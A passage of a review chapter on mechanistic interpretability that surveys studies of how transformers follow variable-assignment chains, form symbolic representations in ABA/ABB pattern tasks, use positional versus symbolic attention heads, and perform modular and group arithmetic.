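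That redirection resembles following a pointer, but in a chain, the result of each lookup has to serve as the query for the next. Even a single lookup uses two layers of the network's limited depth in the smallest known case. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers given directly or through a variable. In the first layer, each assigned number picks up the name of the variable in front of it, and the final equals sign picks up the names of the variables to add. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the numbers with matching names.

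### A small transformer that learns to follow chains

Wu and colleagues trained a transformer only on such chains. Each 17-line program has 16 assignments followed by a query. A shortened version might be `b = 8, f = 3, q = b, h = f, z = q, #z:`, where the last line is the query for z's value. Reaching the answer, 8, takes three assignments, or "hops". The lines that assign f and h are distractors.

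Early versions of the programs allowed the network to succeed without following any chain. For example, it could find the longest chain and give the number at its start. In the final version, each new line has a 30% chance of assigning a digit and otherwise refers to an earlier variable. The generator picks which chain to extend with probability proportional to the cube of the chain's length, so a chain of three is 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one. Most programs therefore contain several long chains, and the network can no longer identify the right one by its length. The queries are split evenly among one, two, three and four hops.

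The network has 12 layers with eight attention heads each, and 37.8 million parameters. Its accuracy rose in two jumps:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | Answers with a digit, but almost at random |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% after a sharp rise | Mostly gives the digit on line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | from 56% to over 99.9% | Follows the chain |

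Five more runs from different random starting points went through the same three phases. A network trained without 10% of the combinations of variable and digit did just as well on those combinations, so it had not memorised the pairs.

The middle-phase heuristic suits these programs. The first line always contains a digit, because there is no earlier variable to refer to, and the generator is weighted toward long chains, which tend to start there. In this phase the network got over 90% of programs right when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% when it was on line 2.

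Why the real skill comes so late is less clear. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, offer one explanation, which they call gradient starvation. An attention head's weights sum to one. If the head puts nearly all its weight on an easily learned token, the correct token gets a weight of about exp(−g), where g is the gap between their scores. The training signal for raising the correct token's score is proportional to that weight, so a gap of 5 shrinks the signal to less than 1% of what it would otherwise be. In their small transformer, blocking the training signal from keywords and punctuation made variable binding appear sooner. Attention to the first line may have held back Wu and colleagues' network in the same way, but that would need a separate test.

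### Tracing a value through the layers

To find the final mechanism, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of the queried chain and patched activations from the changed program into the original. They patched the residual stream one position at a time. When patching single heads, they used only programs whose answer came after line 2, where the heuristic fails. In the chain `b = 8, q = b, z = q, #z:`, the digit takes roughly this route.

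1. It stays at its own position, the "8", until about layer 6.
2. Head 5 of layer 6, with some help from head 7 of layer 7, handles the first hop. The digit is then present at the "b" in "q = b".
3. Head 2 of layer 7, head 3 of layer 8 and head 4 of layer 9 do most of the work for the second and third hops. The digit passes through the "q" in "z = q" and reaches the "z" in the query by about layer 10.
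4. Three heads in layer 11 copy it to the final colon, where the network gives its answer.

Head 3 of layer 8 takes part in both the second and third hops. This suggests that the network represents values similarly at each hop, so that one component can serve more than one of them.

To fetch the right digit, a head has to find the line that defines the variable. The residual stream at the right-hand side of each line contains both the digit and the name on the left of the equals sign, in separate sets of directions. Swaps along these directions succeeded in 92.17% of cases for digits and 87.08% for names. Wu and colleagues chose the directions because a classifier could read digits and names from them, without searching for directions that changed the answer. This makes it less likely that the swaps worked by a route the network doesn't normally use. Because each line stores both, a head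 at a later "b" could find the "8" by matching names, with the name as address and the digit as payload, much like a lookback.

They also found no complete table of variables and values at the end of each line. Their best linear probe recovered only 30.87% of the assigned values, and the whole table in 8.90% of cases. So these positions hold nothing like the sum e of all bindings, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network tracks only the relevant bindings. That can't be quite right, because information flows only from left to right and the query comes last, so on the earlier lines the network must treat the distractors just like the queried chain. A better reading is that each line holds its own variable's value, and the network selects one of these values when it reaches the query.

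The account also doesn't fully explain four-hop programs, where the patching signal disappears after the second link of the chain although the network still answers almost all of them correctly. The digit may reach the end by several routes at once, so that patching any one position changes little, or the network may skip links. The network was also highly accurate on chains of up to 13 hops if the answer wasn't on the first two lines, and a digit that moves one line per layer could not get that far in 12 layers. The 13-hop result needs some caution, because if the programs kept their usual 16 assignments, a chain that long left room for only three distractor lines. Even so, the relay of heads found in shorter programs is clearly not the whole mechanism.

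### Why the first-line heuristic survives

When the answer is on line 1 of a program with two, three or four hops, the model often copies the digit directly to the final colon in one of the first layers, with no visible use of the chain. This shortcut appeared in the middle phase of training and never went away. At the end of training, patching the colon's activation as it entered layer 2 still changed the answer in over 80% of these programs. The corresponding shortcut for line 2 faded.

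Wu and colleagues conclude that the network built its general mechanism on top of the first-line heuristic and overrides the heuristic only when it would give the wrong answer. The heuristic probably survived because training changes weights in response to errors. Where the heuristic already gives the right answer, almost no error remains, so training does little to remove it. The experiments don't show how the network switches between the two.

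The leftover heuristic causes errors that aren't apparent from an accuracy of 99.9%. Wu and colleagues tested the network on programs of 2 to 25 lines. When the answer was on line 2 or later, accuracy stayed high at every length. When it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The network fails on some very short programs that look easy because it applies a rule it learned for programs of a fixed length. Someone who knew only the general mechanism would have predicted success on these programs, so even in a task built around a single skill, a correct description of that skill doesn't fully predict behaviour.

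### The same skill in pretrained models

A network trained only on variable chains should become good at following them. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, tested how well language models trained on general text follow such chains when they must answer without writing out the steps. They gave thirteen base models from the Qwen3, Llama, OLMo-3 and Gemma-3 families programs with three chains each. They measured each model's reach, the longest chain for which it picks the correct starting word from the three at least 80% of the time.

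Reach ranged from 1.4 to 3.6 lines, with a median of 2.2. Qwen3-8B scored 83.5% on chains of three lines, 54% on four and 41.5% on five, compared with 33% for guessing. Only four of the thirteen models scored at least 80% on three lines, the length of the "apple" program. More layers didn't help much. The 32-layer and 64-layer OLMo models both reached about 2.6 lines. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model with 292 billion parameters, reached 4.0.

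Jin and colleagues then made a very small change to Qwen3-8B. They left all its weights as they were and inserted one extra step before layer 14 of 36, which alters the residual stream h at every token:

h ← s·h + B·A·h

The matrix A compresses the 4,096 numbers in h to eight, B expands them back to 4,096, and s is a single scaling factor, which was very close to 1 after training. This is a form of LoRA (low-rank adaptation) with rank eight. The adapter has 2 × 8 × 4,096 + 1 = 65,537 adjustable numbers, under 0.01% of the model's size. Training them on programs with two chains of up to 20 lines raised accuracy on 24-line chains from 15.5% to 99%. A version trained for longer, and on longer chains, handled chains of up to 50 lines.

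Part of that rise comes from the model learning to reply with one of the two starting words, rather than from following chains. These figures count an answer as correct only if the model ranks the right word above every other word in its vocabulary, so a model that never replies with a starting word scores zero. When Jin and colleagues placed the same edit at layer 26, the model scored 54.5%. It had learned to reply with a starting word but chose between the two almost at random. The gain in chain-following is therefore closer to a rise from about 50% to 99%, which is still very large.

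When the program mixed the lines of the two chains in random order, accuracy at 24 lines was only 76.5%. With three chains, which were absent from its training, the edited model scored only 58% at 16 lines, up from 8% before the edit. The edit barely affected prediction of ordinary text, at least on the Wikipedia passages tested.

### The relay through the middle layers

The edit changes each token's vector separately, so the model's original attention heads must move any information between lines. To study what these heads do, Jin and colleagues trained linear probes to predict which of the two chains each line belongs to from the activation at that line. They counted a line as resolved if the probe was right at least 75% of the time, and tracked how far the unbroken run of resolved lines extended from the top of the program.

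In the unedited Qwen3-8B, this frontier reaches line 4 at layer 17 and stops there. The query can work through one or two more links by itself, and then a late layer fetches the word. With the edit, the frontier keeps moving:

| Layer | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last line resolved, of 16 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| How many lines up the chain attention reaches | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

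Jin and colleagues call this a relay. It covers the last 13 lines in seven layers, so some layers must advance it by more than one line. The second row of the table explains the speed. Each line has a parent, the line that defines the variable on its right-hand side. A line attends to its parent and picks up the names of variables further up the chain, since the parent has been collecting names too. It can then use those names to attend directly to lines several steps up and copy their chain identity if they already have it. Probes support this order of events. With the edit, names from three to seven lines up become readable one after another between layers 17 and 23, though accuracy is only 41% for the nearest and 14% for the furthest (chance is 3%).

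This mechanism differs from the one in Wu and colleagues' network, where the digit itself moves from line to line. In Qwen3-8B, the word stays at its original position until about layer 32, however long the chain is, and the query then retrieves it in a single step. Only information about which chain each line belongs to passes from line to line.

Because probes can find information that a network never uses, the case for the relay depends on interventions. The main one blocks each line's attention to its parent:

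| Attention blocked | 6 lines | 8 lines | 12 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the parent, layers 14 to 22 | 53% | 48% | 55% |
| To the matching line of the other chain | 99% | 93% | 90% |
| To the parent, layers 23 to 29 | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Guessing gives 50%, so blocking the parent during the relay destroys the ability, while the other two cuts do little or no damage. Removing heads gives a similar but less clean result. On 16-line programs with the chains mixed together, the edited model picked the right word 89% of the time. Removing ten heads that normally attend to the parent lowered its accuracy to 53%, while removing ten random heads from the same layers lowered it to 83%.

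Jin and colleagues repeated much of this in Ouro-1.4B, a "looped" model that runs its input through the same 24 layers several times. The unedited model's reach stayed at about 2.2 lines after three, four or five loops, even though extra loops should be ideal for following chains. With an edit at layer 6, its reach rose to 60 lines after four loops and at least 160 after eight, then fell to 20 after twelve. The relay advances almost entirely in layers 7 to 15 of each loop.

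### Where the edit stops working

The edit has to come early enough in the network. In Qwen3-8B, moving it from layer 20 to layer 21 cut the model's reach from 20.5 lines to 5.2, and a second training run gave nearly the same drop. A relay that starts earlier continues past layer 21, but an edit made that late can't start one. The number of remaining layers doesn't explain the drop, since 15 still follow layer 21.

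The results from Ouro distinguish between these two explanations. When Jin and colleagues applied the edit only in the last of four loops, the reach was 21.6 lines at layer 6 and 2.6 at layer 20, about the same as with no edit. Applying the edit at layer 20 in every loop did work, but with a delay, because the middle layers ran again in the next loop.

They also tried to predict the limit from the unedited model by finding the layer at which the information about where a line points leaves that line. For four new models, they publicly registered their predictions before seeing the results. Three predictions were within the agreed margin, and the fourth was off by about five layers. Across all nine models they tested, guessing that the limit falls 48% of the way through the network would have been just as accurate, although they chose that figure after seeing the data. The limit is sharp in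 each model, but nobody has a good theory of where it falls.

### Hidden ability or new one?

Isolating the skill let researchers discover that Qwen3-8B can follow long chains, even though its behaviour alone suggested that it can't. They could train the edit easily because the task has an unlimited supply of examples with known answers, and they knew which attention to cut because each line has exactly one parent.

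The best evidence that the model already had most of what it needed before the edit comes from earlier versions of OLMo-3-7B, saved during its original training. Jin and colleagues gave each version the same kind of edit and the same training. Reach was then about 1.5 lines for the version that had seen 21 billion tokens of text, 10.2 at 84 billion and 23.7 at 336 billion. Without the edit, all three stayed below two lines. If the edit itself had contained the skill, it should have worked about equally well in all of them.

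However, three heads in Ouro that barely attend to lines above the parent line in the original model attend strongly to them after the edit. So the original weights can carry out a long relay if given a slightly changed input, but the unedited model doesn't already run one. Jin and colleagues also distinguish a model's default behaviour from the computation it can perform under a specified intervention.

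This matters for the assumption that skills studied in isolation are the building blocks of larger tasks. If an unedited Qwen3-8B solves a problem that needs ten linked lookups, it is probably writing out the intermediate steps or using a different method, because its relay fails after about four lines. A perfect description of the 24-line relay wouldn't explain that behaviour. Jin and colleagues found that similar edits help on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In Qwen3-8B, an edit at layer 6 raised the share of exactly correct answers from 52.9% to 64.3%, while one at layer 30 didn't raise it. But they trained these edits on MuSiQue questions, so the result supports placing the edit in an early layer but doesn't show whether the model answers by a relay.

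The mechanism also depends on the network, so a model's ability to follow assignments is a poor guide to how it does so. Jin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on variable chains. Some learned to attend several lines up, as the edited Qwen3-8B does. One with twelve layers never attended beyond the parent and advanced exactly one line per layer.

Some of the components contribute in both settings. Removing the three heads that attend most strongly to the parent lowered unedited Ouro's accuracy on two-line chains from 91% to 75%. The natural next experiment is to remove such heads from an unedited model and test it on a problem not designed around lookups.

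## What makes a learned mechanism symbolic

Correct answers don't show that a network processes symbols. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) review evidence that modern networks combine familiar elements in new ways and learn from a few examples, abilities that cognitive scientists once treated as signs of a symbolic system. They argue that determining whether networks are symbolic now requires evidence from inside them and a better theory of when one kind of system implements another.

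Much of that evidence comes from a task simpler than following a chain of variables. Marcus and colleagues used patterns of this kind in a 1999 study of rule learning in seven-month-old infants. A language model sees groups of random tokens and has to complete the last group:

`iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe`

The next token should be "ks" because the groups follow the pattern ABA. If the earlier groups had followed ABB ("iac ilege ilege, ptest yi yi"), the correct token would be "ixe".

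### Three conditions

A reasonable test for a symbolic mechanism has three conditions.

1. The internal representation stays the same when the tokens change but their roles don't. Whatever represents "A" should be the same for "iac" as for "ptest".
2. The representation affects the output. Replacing "A" with "B" should change the answer from "ks" to "ixe".
3. The effect carries over to tokens that the researcher didn't use to find the representation.

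One representation has to meet all three. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) ranked attention heads on concepts such as "antonym", first by their effect on the answer and then by how similar their outputs were for the same concept in English, French and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama-3.1-70B, the top 20 heads on the two lists did not overlap. The heads with the most effect on the answer also carried information about the prompt's format. When they added these heads' output from French prompts to an English antonym problem, the model favoured French antonyms.

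The conditions are meant to exclude two simpler methods. If "iac" almost always played the role of A in training, a network could memorize that instead of comparing tokens. It could also learn to copy whatever token is at a fixed position.

| What the activation represents | New tokens, same pattern | Same tokens and pattern, new positions |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics about particular tokens | changes | stays the same |
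| A fixed position | stays the same | changes |
| A symbolic role | stays the same | stays the same |

Most experiments on these patterns change only the tokens, so they are much better at excluding token statistics than positions.

### A three-stage circuit in pretrained models

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama-3.1-70B solves the pattern task. Given two complete groups as examples, the model is right 95% of the time. They propose that three kinds of attention head work in succession.

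1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, act at the third token of each example. They attend to the earlier token that matches it and bring back that token's place in the group, without its identity. The result works as the symbol "A" or "B".
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third tokens of the examples, pick up the symbol there and predict that the same symbol comes next.
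3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, use the predicted symbol as a pointer. They attend to the token that plays this role in the incomplete group and copy it.

To locate the first two kinds, Yang and colleagues patched activations between prompts like these:

`iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe`

`ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks`

The first prompt follows ABA and the second ABB, but the correct answer to both is "ks". If a head carries the symbol (A or B), patching its output from the second prompt into the first should produce "ixe", which is the wrong answer to both. Patching a head that carries only the answer token would not do this. Each head's score is how far the patch shifts the logit difference from "ks" towards "ixe".

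The method for retrieval heads kept the rule and swapped the last two tokens, so that the answer changed but the symbol didn't. Each method picked out a fairly small set of heads. Ablating the highest-scoring heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, whereas the control conditions required ablating almost all the heads in the model.

The evidence for invariance is good but not perfect. A linear probe trained to tell A from B on one set of tokens was 98.6% accurate on entirely different tokens for the abstraction heads and 98.1% for the symbolic induction heads. But the abstraction heads' outputs also retained some information about the tokens. The pattern of similarities between these outputs correlated at 0.56 with the pattern expected from the symbols and at 0.24 with the one expected from the tokens. The symbol therefore seems to occupy only part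 of the vector.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tested the third condition more directly by patching the symbolic induction heads' output from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on ABA from about 60% to 83%, whether or not the two prompts shared any tokens. In the other two models, patches from prompts with different tokens had less effect than patches from prompts with the same tokens: 69% as much in Gemma-2-2B and 52% as much in Qwen3-4B. By this measure, the second stage is fully symbolic in Llama-3.1-8B and partly symbolic in the other two.

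Yang and colleagues found all three stages in nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. The four GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and showed no robust sign of abstraction heads. Ordinary induction heads don't explain the second stage, since a head's score as an ordinary induction head had a correlation of only 0.11 with its score as a symbolic induction head.

Position is harder to rule out. In both ABA and ABB, the first place in the group holds A and the second holds B, so the symbol "A" could simply mean "copy from the first place". Yang and colleagues also found that the symbolic induction heads locate earlier third tokens mainly by their place in the group. The mechanism could still be symbolic, because a variable in a computer program also refers to a location in memory. But experiments on these patterns can't show whether the symbol would still work in a different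 layout. It might not, because the symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce "function vectors" (a correlation of 0.86), the kind of signal that Opiełka and colleagues found to depend on format.

Yang and colleagues found the three stages in verbal analogies, where the rule is a relation between words rather than a position in a group. But symbolic induction heads' scores on synonyms and antonyms had a correlation of −0.63, so heads that mattered more for one relation tended to matter less for the other. The same three-stage description can therefore cover different components, even within one model.

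### The same skill, trained from scratch

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on the pattern task alone. Their main model is a transformer with the dimensions of GPT-2 Small (12 layers with 12 heads each). It receives one complete group of three tokens and the first two tokens of a second, such as `tok13 tok49 tok49 tok7 tok22`, and has to predict the sixth token, here `tok22`.

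The trained network developed the first stage of Yang and colleagues' circuit. Three heads in an early layer attend from the third token to the token it matches, and they produce similar outputs for the same rule regardless of which tokens are used. Patching these heads changes the answer.

Li and Webb did not find the other two stages. The final position holds the last two tokens in separate subspaces, one for the token in role A and one for the token in role B, and the network's output depends on only one of these subspaces. Under one rule, the correct token is already in that subspace. Under the other, the network gradually rotates the subspaces over several layers until the correct token is there. A pretrained model uses the symbol to retrieve a token, while this network uses it to select which of two tokens already present reaches the output.

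Probes show at which layers the change happens. Li and Webb kept the last two tokens fixed, varied which one played the role of A, and trained probes on one rule to identify the right answer. They then tested the probes on the other rule, under which the right answer plays the opposite role. In layers 0 to 4, the probes always predicted the token in the role they had learned, which was now wrong. From layer 7 on, they always predicted the right answer. This evidence is observational, so the rotation is less well supported than the first stage, for which there is also patching evidence.

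### The flip rate

To compare networks, Li and Webb needed a single measure of how far each had developed the symbol. They averaged the activations at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens, which gives a mean vector for each rule at every layer. On a new ABA prompt, they then changed the activation z at that token, in all layers at once:

z ← z − mean(ABA) + mean(ABB)

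On ABB prompts they did the reverse. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gives exactly the answer the other rule requires.

This combines the three conditions. Averaging removes most of what is specific to particular tokens, the intervention tests the effect on the output, and the test prompts use tokens that were not included in the averages. In most of the experiments, however, every token had already appeared in the network's training data.

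The flip rate depended heavily on the training data:

| What varied | Less diverse data | More diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts, with 10,000 tokens in the vocabulary | near 0% with 200 prompts | 100% from 100,000 prompts |
| Vocabulary size, with two rules | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | close to 100% from 500 tokens |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with 2 rules | 95% with 10 rules |
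| Role-token bias | near 0% at full bias | 98% with no bias |

The results for training prompts are the least surprising. Networks trained on very few prompts failed on new ones, and 200 prompts can contain at most 800 of the 10,000 tokens. The comparison between two and ten rules changes pattern length as well as the number of rules, because the two rules are the usual three-token patterns, while the ten are five-token patterns such as ABABA and ABCBA.

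Role-token bias, the share of the vocabulary that plays only one role during training (always A or always B), is more informative. At full bias, the third token alone is enough to identify the rule, because a token that only ever plays A can only end an ABA group, so the network no longer has to compare tokens. As bias increased, the flip rate fell from 98% to near 0%, but accuracy on prompts like those in training stayed near its maximum throughout, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have distinguished these networks.

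Li and Webb showed the difference by swapping the roles at test time, so that tokens that had always served as A now served as B. Networks trained at full bias failed with a 100-token vocabulary, but those with larger vocabularies still did well, even though the same shortcut was available to them. Memorising every token's role may become harder than comparing tokens once the vocabulary is large enough.

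### A mechanism that arrives after the skill

Li and Webb took most of these measurements when a network first reached 95% accuracy. With vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens, they kept training well past that point, and the flip rate eventually rose sharply. At 50 tokens, the 12-layer network's flip rate was still 0% when it had learned the task, and rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps.

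This resembles "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to succeed on new ones. But these networks already succeeded on new prompts while their mechanism was still changing, so their accuracy didn't reveal the change. A researcher who stopped training at 95% accuracy would have analysed a different mechanism than one who trained for longer.

Li and Webb describe the earlier solution as statistical, but they inferred this from the low flip rate and did not trace how the solution works. It can't rely only on facts about individual tokens, because without role-token bias those facts carry no information about the rule. The low flip rate shows only that one kind of representation is missing at one position. The network may have learned to detect repetition separately for each of its 50 tokens, or worked out the rule at another position, where the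 intervention would miss it.

A much smaller network, with two layers and two heads per layer, skipped this phase. Its flip rate was already 96% when it reached 95% accuracy, although it needed more steps than the larger network to get there. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution.

### Symbols without attention

The network's design mattered much less than the data. Li and Webb removed, one at a time, three features of the transformer that might help with symbols. The flip rate was still 100% with separate weights for each position, or with a single projection serving as query, key and value. It was about 90% when a small learned network replaced the dot product in attention.

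A plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, also reached 100% in all five runs with a vocabulary of 10,000. It took about 40,000 steps to learn the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer, and its flip rate fell with role-token bias in the same way. This is notable given Marcus's doubts about such networks.

The perceptron result is weaker evidence than the matching percentage suggests. The perceptron has no separate vector for each position, so Li and Webb had to add the difference between the rules to its entire hidden state. That could change a late instruction such as "output the fifth token" just as easily as a symbol inferred from the third. They say it remains an open question how a perceptron implements the mechanism. It has no symbol abstraction heads, so a high flip rate doesn't identify a particular circuit.

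McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, also found symbolic structure in perceptrons, recurrent networks and transformers, using a different method. They fitted an equation that builds a network's internal vector from pairs of elements and roles, replaced the real vector with the equation's output, and checked whether the network still behaved normally. In a language model, they could move "clever" from the subject to the object of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", after which the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The equation also worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject, even when they had fitted it without any such sentences. Roles like these are less tied to a fixed position than the A and B of a three-token pattern.

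Li and Webb repeated their experiment on a second skill, linking entities to attributes. Given `Alice friendly Bob tall Bob`, with arbitrary tokens in place of the words, the network should answer "tall". Here the flip rate is how often the network gives the other entity's attribute after the binding IDs, the abstract labels that Feng and Steinhardt described, are swapped. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and at or near 100% with every larger vocabulary. Both a transformer and a perceptron reached 100%.

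Bias had a smaller effect than in the pattern task, reducing the flip rate from 100% to 44%. This is probably because the network can learn from the bias that a token is always an attribute, but not whose attribute it is, so it still has to link the pairs.

### Following a symbol or counting positions

*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question of position with two tasks that have the same structure. In the number task, each number gives the distance back to the next step. In `C A D 2 1`, the network starts at "1", goes back one place to "2", then two places to "A", the answer. In the letter task, the second letter of each pair matches the first letter of an earlier pair. In `C2 D5 GD EG`, the network starts at "EG", goes to "GD", then to "D5".

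An attention head can be classified as positional or symbolic by rearranging the input and checking where the head attends. A positional head keeps attending to the same places, whatever tokens are now there, while a symbolic head follows the tokens to their new places. In 12-layer transformers with one head per layer, accuracy reached its maximum only once the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The number task needed positional heads to count back and symbolic heads to pass on the result, while the letter task needed only symbolic heads.

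The two mechanisms differ most on longer inputs. The networks encode position by rotating each query and key through an angle proportional to its place in the sequence. Urrutia and colleagues built single-layer versions of both operations by hand and calculated their discrepancy Δ, the largest gap between the highest and second-highest attention scores at input length n. If the gap is close to zero, the head can't pick out the right token. With rotation angle θ and an alphabet of k letters, the limits are:

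Δ(positional) ≤ min{1 − cos θ, 2π²/n²}

Δ(symbolic) ≤ 1 − cos(2π/k − nθ)

With eight letters and the angles from the trained networks, the limits at 100 tokens are about 0.002 for the positional head and 0.13 for the symbolic head. The networks' performance was consistent with these limits when the researchers lengthened the inputs with irrelevant tokens. Accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90% up to a length of 850, 53 times the training length, while the network for the number task mostly failed on longer inputs.

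GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed the same difference when they answered one-step versions without extended reasoning. At 100 tokens, all three scored below 10% on the number task and above 65% on the letter task. These results fit the theory, but they don't show which heads the models used. Counting back through a long list may also be harder for these models for other reasons.

Urrutia and colleagues use "symbolic" in a weaker sense than Yang and colleagues. A head that finds "G" by looking for "G" follows a literal token, and could do so using a separate learned match for each letter. An ordinary induction head would probably count as symbolic in this sense. Yang and colleagues' symbolic induction heads might even count as partly positional, because they find their targets mainly by their position in the group. A head can be positional in where it looks and symbolic in what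 it carries, or the reverse.

### What this means for studying skills in isolation

Researchers who isolate a skill usually generate the training data themselves, and they often choose the vocabulary for convenience. Li and Webb's results show that this choice can determine which mechanism researchers find. Wu and colleagues' variable programs use single letters and digits, far fewer than the 500 tokens at which the symbol appeared promptly in the pattern task. Their network also relied on a heuristic for a long time before it learned to follow chains. The tasks are too different to establish a common cause, but an easy test would be to train the same network on programs with thousands of variable names.

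A mechanism found in a small network may also not explain how a large model performs the same skill. On ABA and ABB, both kinds of network infer the symbol similarly but apply it differently. Someone who assumed the small network's rotation explained this skill in Llama-3.1-70B would miss the retrieval heads, which that model needs to answer correctly.

Li and Webb suspect that the two missing stages need more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies. Their training prompts also contain only one example each. Yang and colleagues suggest that symbolic induction heads combine evidence from several examples; if so, these heads would be of little use on single-example prompts. Wessel found all three stages active in pretrained models given a single example, so a model that already has the circuit can use it on such prompts. No one has yet tested whether a small network would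 develop the circuit if its training prompts contained several examples.

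## A task that calls for several skills: algebra with unknown symbols

A network can do arithmetic without anything that looks like symbol manipulation. The standard example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so that 100 + 20 modulo 113 is 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer performs this addition. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113, and after about 10,000 passes through the training data it also got nearly all the other sums right.

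The network turns addition into rotation. Its vector for the number a includes cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point at angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. The attention and feed-forward layers multiply the coordinates for a and b and combine the products using the trigonometric identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and its sine counterpart. This gives the point at angle w(a + b). The output layer then rotates back by wc for every candidate answer c, which gives c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is highest, at 1, when c is correct. On a single circle, some wrong answers score nearly as high. With k = 14, for example, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. The network adds the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and at k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99.

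These sines and cosines are called Fourier components. A weighted sum of the five scores accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance. Removing all the others improved performance slightly.

Some networks average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods carry out the same abstract algorithm, in which each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of numbers and the sets overlap at the correct answer. It is less clear why training finds this solution. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a lottery-like competition between frequencies within each neuron, decided by the starting weights.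 *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) tries to derive the preference for Fourier components from statistics of the training data.

Rotation works because the token for 57 always means 57, so training can give it a fixed place on each circle. If "57" meant something different in every problem, the network would need another method.

### Symbols that change meaning

Todd and colleagues built their algebra task to find out what that method would be. The task uses groups, which are sets with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The operation is associative, meaning that (xy)z = x(yz). One element, the identity, leaves every element unchanged when combined with it, and each element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity.

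The training data come from eleven groups. Eight are cyclic groups with three to ten elements, which work like addition modulo the number of elements. The other three are dihedral groups, the symmetries of a triangle, a square and a pentagon, in which xy and yx may differ. Making each training sequence takes three steps.

1. A program picks one group at random, then keeps adding groups with probability 0.7 each time, as long as they have no more than 16 elements in total.
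2. It gives each element its own letter, chosen at random from 16.
3. It draws 200 facts from these groups, such as "mt = k", and strings them together.

The letter g might therefore be the identity in one sequence and a quarter turn of a square in another, as Todd and colleagues put it. The network can infer a letter's meaning only from the facts earlier in the sequence.

The main network has four layers with eight attention heads each and a residual stream of 1,024 numbers, and it is trained to predict the next token. With 200 facts, it could answer about 90% of queries by copying an earlier answer, so Todd and colleagues also tested it on queries where neither the fact nor its reverse had appeared. Given enough facts, it was still almost always right. It did about as well on three eight-element groups that were absent from training.

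### Five candidate algorithms

Todd and colleagues proposed five algorithms that could produce these answers. A group with three elements is enough to illustrate all of them. Call the identity k and the other two elements m and t:

| Algorithm | Query | Earlier facts | Reasoning | Accuracy with 50 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | mm = | mm = t | Repeat the answer t | 100% |
| Commutative copying | tm = | mt = k | Assume that order doesn't matter and answer k | 98% |
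| Identity recognition | tk = | mk = m | k left m unchanged, so tk is t | 99% |
| Closure-based cancellation | mm = | mk = m, mt = k | Only t is left | 97% |
| Associative composition | mm = | tt = m, mt = k, kt = t | m(tt) = (mt)t = kt = t | 60% |

The accuracies come from five test sets, one per algorithm. Each sequence contains the facts needed to apply its set's algorithm. Sequences outside the verbatim copying set never repeat the query exactly, and those in the last three sets also leave out reversed facts. The network's poor results on the associative set suggest that it has only partly learned that algorithm.

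High scores are harder to interpret because the last three sets overlap. A sequence built for identity recognition may also contain enough facts to rule out every wrong answer. The tests separate copying from the rest fairly well, but distinguishing identity recognition from cancellation required interventions inside the network.

### The copying head

Todd and colleagues looked for the components behind copying by patching one attention head at a time from a sequence where copying was possible into one where it wasn't. Head 3.6 (head 6 of the last layer, counting layers from zero) raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head raised it by more than 0.08. Head 3.6 was also the only head with a large effect on commutative copying, at 0.48.

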